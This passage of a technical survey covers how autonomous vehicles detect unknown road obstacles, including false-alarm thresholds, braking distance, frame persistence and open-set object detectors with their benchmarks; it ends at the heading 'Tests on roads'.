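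Most of the validation drives should contain no unknown objects, because they are used to count false alarms. Nobody has to outline every object in these drives. The engineers run the complete system, including any smoothing and region filters, and count the flagged regions that would make the vehicle brake. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within a fixed number per kilometre, because a lower threshold catches more unknown objects. They then use a second set of drives with staged obstacles to measure how many the system misses.

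The distance engineers must drive to test a threshold depends on the false-alarm rate they allow. If false alarms occur independently at an average of one per 1,000 km, the chance of driving 3,000 km without any is exp(−3), or about 5%. Engineers would therefore need to drive about 3,000 km without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one per 1,000 km. Each false alarm during the test would increase the required distance.

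*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) addresses the same problem for factory images by setting a threshold from the ranked scores of normal images. It finds that 150 images are too few to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. The guarantee requires 299 images, and they must be independent. A thousand video frames of one wet street are closer to a single sample.

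*MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for finding lesions in brain scans, offers a way to report whether a threshold transfers. It sets a limit on the volume of healthy tissue wrongly flagged, chooses the threshold on validation scans, and reports the volume wrongly flagged on the test scans. It also finds the threshold that would have met the limit on the test scans, but only to measure the gap. A driving test could likewise report a limit of one alarm per 100 km alongside the rate on unfamiliar roads, say eight per 100 km.

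A threshold tuned on a varied validation set may still not hold on new data. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), thresholds tuned on diverse scans gave very different false positive rates on three sets of healthy people. This is a reason to report driving results separately for each country, camera and type of weather, since a good average could hide a threshold that fails in some conditions, such as at night.

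### Stopping distance and running time

The threshold also has to work while the obstacle is still far enough away. A car at 100 km/h travels 27.8 metres per second. If it starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 6 m/s², it needs

27.8 × 0.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 14 + 64 = 78 metres.

On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the vehicle would need about 143 metres. The half second has to cover taking the image, processing it, deciding to brake and building up brake pressure.

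The table shows how far the car travels while each method processes one image. The times come from different hardware and image sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Hardware | Time per image | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small PixOOD, 640 pixels wide | Jetson AGX Orin, for vehicles and robots | 0.013 s | 0.4 m |
| LARAD | RTX 4090 | 0.073 s | 2 m |
| RbA | A100 | 0.18 s | 5 m |
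| SAFe | RTX A6000 | 7.7 s | 214 m |

With SAFe, the car would travel 214 metres before getting the first result, almost three times its stopping distance. Delić and colleagues attribute 75% of SAFe's running time to the correction with SAM 3. Without it, SAFe would still take about 1.9 seconds, during which the car would travel 53 metres. SAFe has the best obstacle results on SMIYC, but it is too slow for emergency braking at this speed on that hardware.

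RbA fits into the half second, but with little time to spare. If an obstacle comes into view just after the camera takes an image, the system has to finish processing that image before it can process the next one. This could take up to 0.37 seconds, leaving 0.13 seconds for everything else.

de Martino and colleagues made PixOOD fast enough by using the small version of DINOv2, reducing the image size and moving the final scoring step to the graphics processor. On the Orin, the time per image fell from 240 to 13 milliseconds, not counting the time to load and normalise the image. However, they measured the 87.5% AP on Lost and Found with images 2,048 pixels wide and the 13 milliseconds with images 640 pixels wide. At the smaller size, they report accuracy only on railway scenes with artificial obstacles, where AP was 39.5% and FPR95 was 37.4%. These results don't show whether the fast version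 can find small obstacles on a road.

### Obstacles at stopping distance

With the camera from the earlier example, an object 30 cm wide appears about 8 pixels wide at 78 metres. If the system shrinks the image from 2,048 to 640 pixels across, the object becomes 2.4 pixels wide, much narrower than a DINOv2 patch, which is 14 pixels wide.

Laskar and colleagues report F1 by object size for the ISSU still images, where size is the side length of a square with the same area as the object. All the methods were trained on Indian roads.

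| Object size | PixOOD | RbA | EAM | UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 16 pixels | 22.4% | 11.9% | 17.2% | 28.5% |
| 16 to 48 pixels | 43.6% | 32.7% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| 48 to 112 pixels | 51.2% | 71.4% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| Over 112 pixels | 20.3% | 69.9% | 68.2% | 68.3% |

The object at 78 metres would fall into the smallest group, where even UNO reaches an F1 of only 28.5%. At 90 metres, the same object would be below ISSU's minimum size and would not be counted. Poor outlines and false alarms also lower F1, but small objects remain a problem even on familiar roads.

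A small object nearby can also cover as many pixels as a large one far away, and the vehicle has less time to react to the nearby one. A threshold test should therefore record the distance at which the system first flags each staged obstacle. The results could then include the share of obstacles flagged while the car was still more than 78 metres away, using the threshold that met the false-alarm budget.

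### Persistence over frames

Engineers can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold by requiring a region to persist over several images. Suppose a camera takes ten images per second, which is 360 per kilometre at 100 km/h. If one clean image in 1,000 contains a false alarm, the car gets one about every 2.8 km. If false alarms were independent and the system required detections in two of three consecutive images, a false alarm would occur about once every 1,400 km.

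The rule would also detect more obstacles than one that requires three flags in a row. If the system flags an obstacle in 80% of images, again independently, the chance of at least two flags in three images is 90%, but the chance of three is only 51%. Waiting for the third image takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 5.6 metres.

Real errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. A patch of odd asphalt looks odd in every image, and a crate that looks like road may keep looking like road until the car is close. False alarms will therefore fall much less than if errors were independent, and engineers have to measure the reduction on the validation drives. The system must also allow for the car's own movement, because an obstacle shifts and grows in the image as the car approaches.

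*Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (2024) criticised frame-by-frame testing as unrealistic and proposed measures that take delay into account. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) compared image and video methods on four sets of driving videos. Three came from earlier datasets, including Lost and Found. For the fourth, AsRO, they selected 12,480 frames from China with objects such as traffic cones, dustbins and tricycles on the road.

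They measured persistence with a score called video consistency. For a sequence of frames, it takes the pixels that belong to an obstacle in every frame and calculates the share that the method flags in every frame. A method could get a perfect score by flagging the whole image, so the team also calculated the consistency of the background. Their combined score is

VC* = 2 × VC(obstacle) × VC / (VC(obstacle) + VC).

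If the two values are 0.6 and 0.9, VC* is 0.72. A method that flags everything gets values of 1 and 0, so its VC* is 0. The score compares fixed pixel positions, so it doesn't follow an object that moves across the image.

Their best video method, CC-SAM2, adds a decoder for known classes to SAM 2, which keeps a memory of earlier frames. The table compares it with the best image method for each measure. All values are percentages.

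| Test videos | FPR95, best image method | FPR95, CC-SAM2 | VC*, best image method | VC*, CC-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 22.8 | 6.2 | 52.1 | 54.2 |
| SOS, Germany | 7.7 | 3.7 | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| LidarSOD, India | 26.1 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| AsRO, China | 64.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 8.3 |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest FPR95 on all four sets, but the gain on Indian roads is tiny. Its consistency is better on three sets and clearly worse on SOS, where the plain maximum logit does best. On Lost and Found, its F1 for regions is 14.7%, compared with 46.7% for EAM.

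The comparison also doesn't show how much the earlier frames contribute, because CC-SAM2 benefits from SAM 2's extensive pretraining too. In a separate test on SOS, AP fell from 65.3% with two frames to 42.6% with four and 16.9% with eight. Rai and colleagues suspect that the frames, at about three per second, were too far apart. At 100 km/h, a car travels about nine metres between frames.

The team also removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels from SOS and Lost and Found, and those smaller than 100 pixels from LidarSOD. With the camera in the example, an object 30 cm wide and high covers 225 pixels at 40 metres. At 78 metres, where a car travelling at 100 km/h has to start reacting, the object covers about 59 pixels, so all three tests would have excluded it.

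## How object detectors learn to treat unknown objects as background

A segmentation network scores every pixel, so engineers can lower the threshold until the system flags even a hard-to-detect obstacle. An object detector scores only the boxes it outputs, so if no box covers a mattress on the road, lowering the threshold won't help detect it. Training causes part of this problem because it penalises the detector for finding objects that annotators didn't label.

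### From proposals to final boxes

Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. A mattress can disappear at each of these steps:

1. The proposal network lays thousands of candidate boxes over the image and adjusts their positions. If none fits the mattress, the later steps receive at most fragments of it.
2. The network gives each candidate an objectness score between 0 and 1 and passes on the best thousand or so. A mattress with low objectness drops out.
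3. A classifier divides a probability of 1 among the known classes and an extra class, background. The more probability background gets, the less remains for the known classes.
4. The detector discards boxes whose known-class probability is below a confidence cut-off.
5. Where boxes of the same class overlap strongly, duplicate removal keeps only the one with the highest score. A mattress labelled as a car can lose its box to a real car beside it.

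During training, a matching step compares the candidates with the boxes annotators drew. Candidates that closely overlap one of these boxes become positive examples, and those that overlap none become negative examples.

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that detectors ignore the background probability at test time, because it can exceed the correct class's probability even for known objects. A region with a probability of 0.6 for background and 0.3 for car is therefore reported as a car with a confidence of 0.3, unless the confidence cut-off is higher.

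Engineers usually choose the cut-off that gives the best accuracy on known classes. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested a Faster R-CNN, trained on BDD100K driving images, on two sets of photographs chosen for their unknown objects. No box passed the cut-off in 59% of the images in one set and 45% in the other. Closed-set training is meant to produce an empty output here, but a rejection method that rescores the final boxes then has nothing to rescore.

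Query-based detectors, such as Deformable DETR, replace the proposals with a fixed set of queries, trained much like those of Mask2Former. Because training matches each labelled object with only one query, these detectors need no duplicate removal. An unknown object can still be missed if no query outlines it or if the detection's confidence is too low.

### Unlabelled objects and absent ones

Suppose a training image shows a traffic cone, but the annotators boxed only vehicles and people. The proposal network gives the cone an objectness p of 0.8. No labelled box overlaps the cone, so training treats it as a negative example, with the cross-entropy loss

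−log(1 − p) = −log 0.2 = 1.61.

If the cone had been labelled, the same output would have given a loss of only −log 0.8, or 0.22. Training reduces the loss by lowering the logit behind the score, and for a negative example the size of this reduction is proportional to p. The higher the cone's objectness, the more each training step lowers its logit. A patch of asphalt with an objectness of 0.05 has its logit lowered by only one sixteenth as much as the cone's. With a step size of 1, the cone's logit would fall from 1.39 to 0.59 and its objectness from 0.8 to 0.64.

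Faster R-CNN computes this loss on a random sample of regions, so an unlabelled object is not penalised in some passes. But if the cone reaches the classifier, training can penalise it again, because the target class for an unmatched region is "background". A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes has no such penalty on void pixels.

If mattresses appear in no training image, training neither lowers their objectness scores nor teaches the detector to find them. A mattress's score then depends on how much it resembles labelled objects or background. Sarkar, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations*, argue that proposal networks overfit to the known classes and therefore do worse on objects with other shapes.

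Labelling cones, or leaving them out of the loss, would help directly with cones, but it would help with mattresses only if the detector learned something about objects in general. Most tests can't separate the two cases. Many use detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a photo collection with boxes for 20 everyday classes. The unknown objects in these tests include beds and laptops, which probably also appear without labels in the VOC training photographs.

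### Elephants reported as cows

Standard detection tests count a false box on an elephant and a false box on a patch of grass as the same kind of error. Dhamija and colleagues designed the first test protocol to separate them, and used it to compare three detectors that reject regions in different ways:

- Faster R-CNN has a background class.
- RetinaNet has no background class, but scores each known class independently, so all the scores can be low at once.
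- YOLOv2 first estimates whether a region contains a known object at all.

None of these designs reliably rejects unknown objects, so training on unlabelled objects evidently doesn't suppress all of them. In example pictures with elephants, a Faster R-CNN trained on VOC predicted a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet predicted a cow with 0.77. YOLOv2's objectness score was also high for many unknown objects, so Dhamija and colleagues interpret it as a measure of objects in general.

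They also introduced a measure called Wilderness Impact (WI). Let TP be the number of correct detections of known objects, FP the false detections that don't come from unknown objects, and FP_u the unknown objects reported as a known class. Then

WI = FP_u / (TP + FP).

If a detector makes 80 correct detections and 20 false ones, and unknown objects cause 15 more false ones, its precision falls from 80/100 to 80/115. WI is the first precision divided by the second, minus 1, which gives 0.15 here. This equals 15/100, the number of false detections caused by unknown objects divided by the number of all other detections. Researchers usually calculate WI at the cut-off where the detector finds 80% of known objects.

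Absolute open-set error (AOSE) simply counts the unknown objects reported as a known class. In the example, it is 15.

Sarkar and colleagues applied both measures to Faster R-CNN, mixing 5,000 VOC test images with COCO images that contain no VOC class. They measured known-class accuracy as mean average precision, which was 80.1% on the VOC images alone.

| Added COCO images | WI | AOSE | Known-class accuracy |
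|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16.1% | 12,409 | 74.5% |
| 10,000 | 24.2% | 24,636 | 70.1% |
| 20,000 | 32.9% | 48,618 | 63.9% |

The detector is the same in every row, so both measures depend heavily on how many unknown objects the test contains. A WI of 33% on this mixture is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a drive with one unknown object every hundred kilometres.

Neither measure counts missed objects, so a detector that ignores every mattress has a WI and an AOSE of zero. In one of Sarkar and colleagues' experiments, a change to the proposal network lowered AOSE from 16,301 to 6,758, mainly because the detector had almost stopped working. Its known-class accuracy fell from 61.1% to 15.9%.

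### VOS and OpenDet

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) trains a detector on artificial outliers, so it doesn't need pictures of unknown objects. It fits a bell curve to the features of each known class, samples feature vectors from it, and keeps only the least likely ones. If the features were single numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the five least likely of 10,000 samples would lie beyond about ±3.5. VOS then trains the detector to give these outliers a different energy from real known objects. At test time, a box with an energy similar to the outliers' counts as unknown.

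VOS can help when a detector labels a mattress as a car, but its artificial outliers don't train the proposal network to locate unknown objects. In the test by Montoya and colleagues, VOS reduced the share of images without any box only from 59% to 54% in one set and from 45% to 40% in the other.

The usual benchmark for VOS uses AUROC and FPR95 to measure how well the energy score separates boxes on known objects from false boxes, so it doesn't count unknown objects that the detector misses. If a detector misses a group of camels but draws a false "car" box elsewhere in the picture, rejecting that box improves the result even though the camels remain undetected.

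OpenDet instead uses a contrastive loss that pulls the features of each known class together and pushes different classes apart, to make an unknown object more likely to fall in a gap between them. It also learns a probability for "unknown" from regions whose classification is uncertain. Each region's weight in this training is q(1 − q)^α, where q is the probability of the correct known class. With α = 1, a region with q = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while one with q = 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05.

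Sarkar and colleagues compared OpenDet with Faster R-CNN on 5,000 VOC images and 5,000 COCO images containing 20 unknown classes. Their own method adds a change to the proposal network and two changes to how the known classes are arranged, one of which aligns the classes' features with text descriptions from CLIP.

| Method | WI | AOSE | Known-class accuracy | AP for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
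| Faster R-CNN | 18.4% | 15,118 | 58.5% | 0% |
| OpenDet | 15.0% | 11,286 | 58.8% | 14.9% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 9.6% | 9,267 | 58.5% | 18.5% |

Faster R-CNN scores zero in the last column because it has no "unknown" label. OpenDet adds one without losing accuracy on known classes, but it still labels thousands of unknown objects as known. In a larger test with 60 unknown classes, its AP for unknown objects was only 4.4%.

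### Region-consistent detection

A detector can also give conflicting labels to slightly shifted boxes around the same object, for example labeling a deer "cow" in some boxes and "unknown" in others. Duplicate removal doesn't resolve the conflict if it compares only boxes of the same class. *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with OCSI-Net, a method built on OpenDet.

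OCSI-Net groups boxes that overlap with an IoU of at least 0.6. It crops the area they cover, extracts features with a frozen DINOv3 network and measures how well the whole region fits the known classes. It deletes the group's known-class boxes if the fit is poor and the unknown boxes if the fit is good. For example, if a deer has three "cow" boxes and two "unknown" boxes, a poor fit leaves only the two unknown boxes.

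Training also gives candidate boxes 2.2 times their usual weight in learning the unknown probability if their IoU with a labelled object is between 0.3 and 0.6, because a small shift in such a box can easily change the decision.

Tang and colleagues tested on animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs. In each test, the unknown objects were kinds from the same group that were missing from the training labels, such as unlabelled bird species. Each cell gives AP for known objects, then for unknown objects, in per cent.

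| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.8 / 35.3 | 39.9 / 17.0 | 62.2 / 24.2 | 50.0 / 3.1 |
| VOS | 39.5 / 16.0 | 40.9 / 9.1 | 59.4 / 8.7 | 49.1 / 4.7 |
| OpenDet | 36.9 / 33.0 | 38.7 / 14.4 | 63.3 / 27.0 | 51.8 / 9.9 |
| OCSI-Net | 42.2 / 38.6 | 42.5 / 19.8 | 63.4 / 40.5 | 51.3 / 13.0 |

Faster R-CNN's results for unknown objects here must come from an added rule that labels some of its boxes as unknown. This simple approach beats both VOS and OpenDet on animals and vehicles, so their specialised training doesn't help in every test. OCSI-Net improves on OpenDet in all four tests, but its AP for unknown traffic signs, the test closest to driving, is only 13.0%. Because the unknown objects resemble the known ones, the results are weak evidence of how well these detectors would handle a very different object, such as a mattress.

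On birds, the new training weights alone raised OpenDet's AP for unknown objects from 27.0% to an average of 35.3%, and the region check alone raised it to 33.8%. Together they raised it to 40.5%. But when Tang and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with a frozen ResNet-50, the complete method averaged 36.1%, less than one point above the training weights alone. Most of the gain from adding the region check to the new weights therefore depends on DINOv3, which may have learned from pictures of the supposedly unknown birds.

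The region check can also make matters worse, because it only deletes boxes. If all five boxes on the deer are labelled "cow" and the region fits no known class, deleting them leaves the deer undetected. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes suppresses too much and misses objects. For a vehicle, detecting a deer as a cow is usually safer than not detecting it. In crowded scenes, overlapping boxes can also join neighbouring objects into one group, and the method then makes a single decision for the whole group.

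### NAN-SPOT

Detectors draw boxes around some unknown objects but discard those boxes because their confidence is low. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) try to recover these boxes without retraining the detector. Their method, NAN-SPOT, takes a Deformable DETR trained on COCO's 80 classes and adds a small model that estimates whether each box contains any object.

The added signal is the negative-aware norm (NAN), calculated from the last feature vector z that the detector produces for a box:

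NAN = (|z₁| + … + |z_d|) / number of positive values in z.

The vectors (2, −1, 3, −2) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have absolute values that add up to 8. The first has two positive values and a NAN of 4, while the second has four positive values and a NAN of 2. Known and unknown objects tend to have a higher NAN than background, but so do some tiny fragments and boxes along the edge of the image. The small model therefore combines NAN with the detector's confidence and the box's size and position.

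For the final label, a box with high confidence keeps its known class, a box with low confidence but high objectness becomes unknown, and the rest count as background. An ordinary cut-off would discard a box with a confidence of 0.1 around a mattress, but this rule could keep it as unknown if its objectness is high.

Zhang and colleagues tested NAN-SPOT on COCO-Open, a set of 890 COCO images in which they had labelled 1,853 unknown objects. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that a detector finds and reports as unknown. PROB and HYP-OW are retrained detectors built on the same design.

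| Method | Known-class accuracy | Unknown recall | WI | AOSE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROB | 48.4% | 37.6% | 7.03 | 1,855 | 140 hours |
| HYP-OW | 48.6% | 37.5% | 5.96 | 881 | 142 hours |
| NAN-SPOT | 49.3% | 39.2% | 4.88 | 308 | about 1 minute |

The comparison of training times leaves out the time needed to train the detector that NAN-SPOT starts from. NAN-SPOT also learns from about 400 images with labels for unknown objects, so its small model learns directly which low-confidence boxes to keep.

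NAN itself contributes little. Without it, unknown recall was 37.4%, about the same as PROB's. The low AOSE probably comes from the confidence cut-off of 0.25 for known classes, since two versions with different objectness models had exactly the same AOSE. AOSE can also count several boxes on one object. OW-DETR, an older detector in the same test, had an AOSE of 3,755, about twice the number of labelled unknown objects.

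For road scenes, Zhang and colleagues show only example pictures, in which NAN-SPOT flags traffic barriers as unknown. These pictures give no miss rate.

### Objects that never get a box

NAN-SPOT can recover boxes that the detector discarded but can't add new ones. If no query outlines the mattress, NAN-SPOT has no feature vector from which to calculate NAN. OCSI-Net has the same limit because it keeps the positions of the boxes it receives. VOS and OpenDet retrain the detector, which may slightly change the proposals, but their added losses only help classify existing regions.

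Of these repairs, only the method of Sarkar and colleagues directly changes how the detector finds objects. It trains the proposal network on both objectness and centredness, which measures how close a proposal's centre is to that of a labelled object. Position and shape should carry over to new classes better than the appearance of known ones. In a test with 40 unknown classes, adding centredness to the two class-alignment changes raised AP for unknown objects from 12.3% to 14.0%. AP doesn't distinguish between gains from new boxes and gains from better scores for existing ones. The method also keeps the ordinary objectness loss, which can still train the network to treat unlabelled cones as background. Dropping this loss avoids that problem, but training on centredness alone caused the collapse to 15.9% known-class accuracy.

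## Measuring how many unknown objects a detector finds

AP for unknown objects depends both on how many of them a detector boxes and on how it ranks those boxes. Unknown recall measures only the first:

unknown recall = annotated unknown objects with a matching "unknown" box / all annotated unknown objects.

A box usually matches an object if their IoU is at least 0.5. Suppose a test contains 200 annotated unknown objects, and a detector boxes 90 of them, 50 as unknown and 40 as cars. Its unknown recall is 25%, because the 40 labelled as cars count as missed. Zhang and colleagues averaged recall over stricter overlap thresholds in their NAN-SPOT tests, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones below.

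### Classes revealed in stages

Most published figures come from a protocol introduced in *Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021), along with the ORE detector. The protocol divides COCO's 80 classes into four tasks of 20. In Task 1, the detector learns the PASCAL VOC classes, such as car, person and horse. The test images also show objects from the other 60 classes, which the detector should box and label "unknown". In Task 2, it receives labels for 20 of those classes, including truck and parking meter, and 40 remain unknown. All 80 classes are known in Task 4, so unknown recall can be measured only in the first three tasks.

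The detector should find an object before anyone names it. In one example from *OW-DETR* (Gupta, Narayan and colleagues, 2022), the detector flags a parking meter as unknown in Task 1 and labels it a parking meter in Task 2.

In practice, a person would look through the flagged objects and label those worth learning. The benchmark skips this step and supplies the new labels regardless of what the detector found. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) proposes a "practical mode" in which the detector from one task has to find the regions that provide training data for the next. In this mode, low recall also hurts later accuracy on known classes.

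The protocol also tests whether a detector can still detect earlier classes after training on new ones. When Joseph and colleagues trained an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the Task 2 classes, its accuracy on the Task 1 classes fell from 56.2% to 4.1%. Further training on a small, balanced set of stored examples raised it to 51.1%.

### Related classes in M-OWODB and S-OWODB

ORE's split puts most animals and vehicles in Task 1 but leaves elephant, bear, zebra, giraffe and truck for Task 2. Gupta and colleagues call this a data leak, because a detector trained on horses has already learned many of the features that zebras share. Their stricter split keeps each broad group together. Animals, people and vehicles come first, followed by appliances, accessories, outdoor objects and furniture, then sports and food, and finally electronics, indoor objects and kitchenware. *PROB* (Zohar, Wang and Yeung,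 2022) named the original split M-OWODB, for mixed groups, and the stricter one S-OWODB, for separated groups.

Resemblance to a known class doesn't always help. In another example from Gupta and colleagues, the detector boxed zebras and giraffes accurately but labelled them as horses, so they count as misses in unknown recall.

Few of M-OWODB's unknown test objects belong to classes related to the known ones. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, calculated that 90% to 97% of these objects belong to no broad COCO group with at least two known classes, compared with 100% in S-OWODB. The splits also use different images, with 16,551 training images for Task 1 in M-OWODB and 89,490 in S-OWODB. Related classes alone therefore can't explain a difference in recall between the two splits.

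### From ORE to the 2026 results

ORE is designed to undo the training penalty on unlabelled objects. It takes the proposals with the highest objectness that overlap no labelled object and trains on them as "unknown". OW-DETR, built on Deformable DETR, instead chooses the five unmatched boxes per image where the backbone's features respond most strongly. Heo, Park and Park (2026) argue in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* that boxes selected in these ways often contain background or part of a known object.

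PROB avoids guessing. It fits one bell curve to the features of all its queries and pulls those of labelled objects towards the centre. If d is a query's distance from the centre, adjusted for the spread of the features, its objectness is

exp(−d²).

A query at a distance of 0.5 has an objectness of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has an objectness of 0.02. PROB multiplies the class probabilities by the objectness. It learns objectness without negative examples, so training doesn't lower the score of an unlabelled traffic cone.

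The table gives unknown recall in per cent. ORE's figures are for the method without a step that learned from images with labelled unknown objects. IPOW is the method from *Knowing the Unknown* (2026).

| Method | M-OWODB, Tasks 1 / 2 / 3 | S-OWODB, Tasks 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ORE, 2021 | 4.9 / 2.9 / 3.9 | 1.5 / 3.9 / 3.6 |
| OW-DETR, 2022 | 7.5 / 6.2 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 6.2 / 6.9 |
| PROB, 2022 | 19.4 / 17.4 / 19.6 | 17.6 / 22.3 / 24.8 |
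| IPOW, 2026 | 50.1 / 41.9 / 46.3 | 34.7 / 32.6 / 44.3 |

DEUS, a method by Heo and colleagues, gives known and unknown objects separate sets of directions in feature space and trains the detector to place background regions between them. The paper reports that DEUS had higher unknown recall in every task than the earlier methods it was compared with.

NEST finds more unknown objects by changing how the detector ranks boxes for its final output. The detector it builds on had already boxed 61% of the unknown objects in M-OWODB's Task 1 and labelled them as unknown, but dropped them from the final output because background regions scored higher. NEST ranks boxes by how well they are likely to fit an object of any class. It learns this only from boxes that overlap labelled objects, so boxes on unlabelled objects don't count as bad examples. Its recall of unknown objects was between 29.8% and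 43.5% across the two standard splits and a third with randomly ordered classes. That beat every method in the paper's comparison, but its 29.8% on S-OWODB's Task 2 is below IPOW's 32.6%.

Pretraining can distort these comparisons. *Detecting the open-world objects with the help of the Brain* (2023) reported that GLIP, a detector trained on 64 million images with text, found 52.6%, 54.5% and 53.3% of unknown objects on S-OWODB. Many of the "unknown" classes were probably in its training data. *REAL-OW* (2026) therefore compares its method only with those that don't use large outside models to identify possible unknown objects.

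### Extra boxes and missing labels

Unknown recall does not penalise false alarms. Without a limit on the number of boxes, a detector could cover the image with boxes of every size, call them all unknown and find nearly everything. Zohar and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they switched off the part of PROB's training that pulls labelled objects towards the centre. Unknown recall in Task 1 rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, but the detector flagged many patches of background, and its accuracy on known classes fell from 59.5% to 39.3%.

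The limit on boxes per image varies between papers. *OW-DETR* counts the 50 highest-scoring boxes, and NEST allows 100. Part of NEST's gain also comes from using more of its boxes for unknown objects. With equal numbers of unknown boxes, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the methods it was compared with.

An older reference detector trained with labels for the unknown classes reached only 31.6%, 40.5% and 42.6% on M-OWODB. IPOW exceeds these results in every task, so they are not an upper bound, although Zohar and colleagues call them one.

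False alarms are hard to count because the labels are incomplete. Suppose the test images contain 100 unknown objects, of which annotators labelled 40. A detector finds 60 objects, including 30 of the labelled ones.

| | Measured | True |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30/40 = 75% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Precision, with no other boxes | 30/60 = 50% | 60/60 = 100% |

The other 30 boxes surround real objects but look like false alarms. Gupta and colleagues chose recall over AP for this reason. But recall is accurate only if labelled objects are as easy to find as unlabelled ones. In the example, the detector found 75% of the labelled objects but only 50% of the unlabelled ones. Real annotators probably favour large, obvious objects too, which would make measured recall too high.

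Missing labels can outnumber the existing ones. COCO-Open, the test set for NAN-SPOT, is a relabelled version of COCO-Mixed that has almost the same number of images but 1,853 labelled unknown objects instead of 433. The newly labelled objects include traffic cones. Under the old labels, a detector that found every unknown object would have had about three quarters of its correct boxes counted as false.

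### Is "detect any unknown object" a well-defined task?

Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022) argue in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* that more labelling can't solve the whole problem. An image classifier decides whether a picture fits a known class, but a detector must first decide which parts of the picture to box. Training labels define this for known classes, but "anything but the known classes" includes a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights, and nobody can specify in advance which of these are objects. Hosoya and colleagues conclude that the task is ill-posed, and that the accuracy of detecting unknown objects is therefore hard to measure. Wilderness Impact and open-set error don't measure it, because they count only unknown objects reported as known.

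Their alternative defines a broad group in advance, such as animals or traffic signs, but allows it to include classes the detector wasn't trained on. For example, a driver-assistance system might be trained on the signs of one region and have to flag unfamiliar signs in another. Annotators can then label every sign, and researchers can calculate AP for the unknown ones.

A simple rule did surprisingly well in this setting. It divides a box's highest class score by its second-highest and labels the object unknown if the ratio is below a threshold. With a threshold of 4, scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give a ratio of 2, so the object is labeled unknown, while scores of 0.8 and 0.05 give a ratio of 16, so it is assigned a known class. Hosoya and colleagues applied the rule to FCOS, an ordinary detector. The table shows average AP for unknown objects.

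| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Birds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 9.9% |
| FCOS with the ratio rule | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |

OpenDet did better than the rule only on birds and traffic signs, and none of the methods came close to practical use on signs.

A later test set, COCO-Open, partly addresses the objection. It leaves out ambiguous pictures, such as a bowl of soup in which each vegetable might or might not be an object, and has much more thorough labels for the rest. This makes one test set usable, but its annotators still decided what counts as an object.

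In driving, location can determine which unknown objects count, as it does in obstacle segmentation. A tyre needs its own box if it is loose in the lane, but not if it is on a car. This criterion can also include a mattress on the road, which a vehicle has to avoid but the narrower task would exclude because it belongs to no group of known classes. Annotators still have to decide details such as the minimum size of debris, but they no longer have to define "object" for every possible scene.

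### Near, far and farther unknowns

Montoya and colleagues tested how the kind of unknown object affects detection. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, they sorted photographs into a "near" set, whose unknown objects, such as foxes, zebras and laptops, resemble known dogs, horses and televisions, and a "far" set, whose unknown objects have no close match. For detectors trained on the driving images of BDD100K, they used a "farther" set of photographs from COCO and Open Images. They checked the pictures by hand because an earlier version of the benchmark had people and other known objects in images that were supposed to contain none.

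Methods that apply rejection scores to the output of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR correctly identified about 14% of the near unknowns on average. In the farther set, this fell to about 3% for scores based on the detector's outputs and about 9% for scores based on its internal features. Near unknowns were also the most likely to receive a known label. AUROC and FPR95 did not differ clearly between the sets because both metrics exclude objects for which the detector predicted no box.

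In image classification, unknown objects that resemble known classes are usually the hardest to reject. The resemblance also makes it harder for a detector to reject a known label for the object, but it helps the detector find the object. A detector may therefore be most likely to draw no box around a very unusual object on the road.

The farther results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the detectors behind them had different training data and known classes, and were less accurate even on their own test images. Faster R-CNN's known-class accuracy was 31% on BDD100K and 49% on VOC. The switch from street scenes to general photographs may also have lowered recall. The scores covered only boxes that passed the confidence cut-off, so a lower cut-off might have recovered some of the missing objects.

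### Tests on roads

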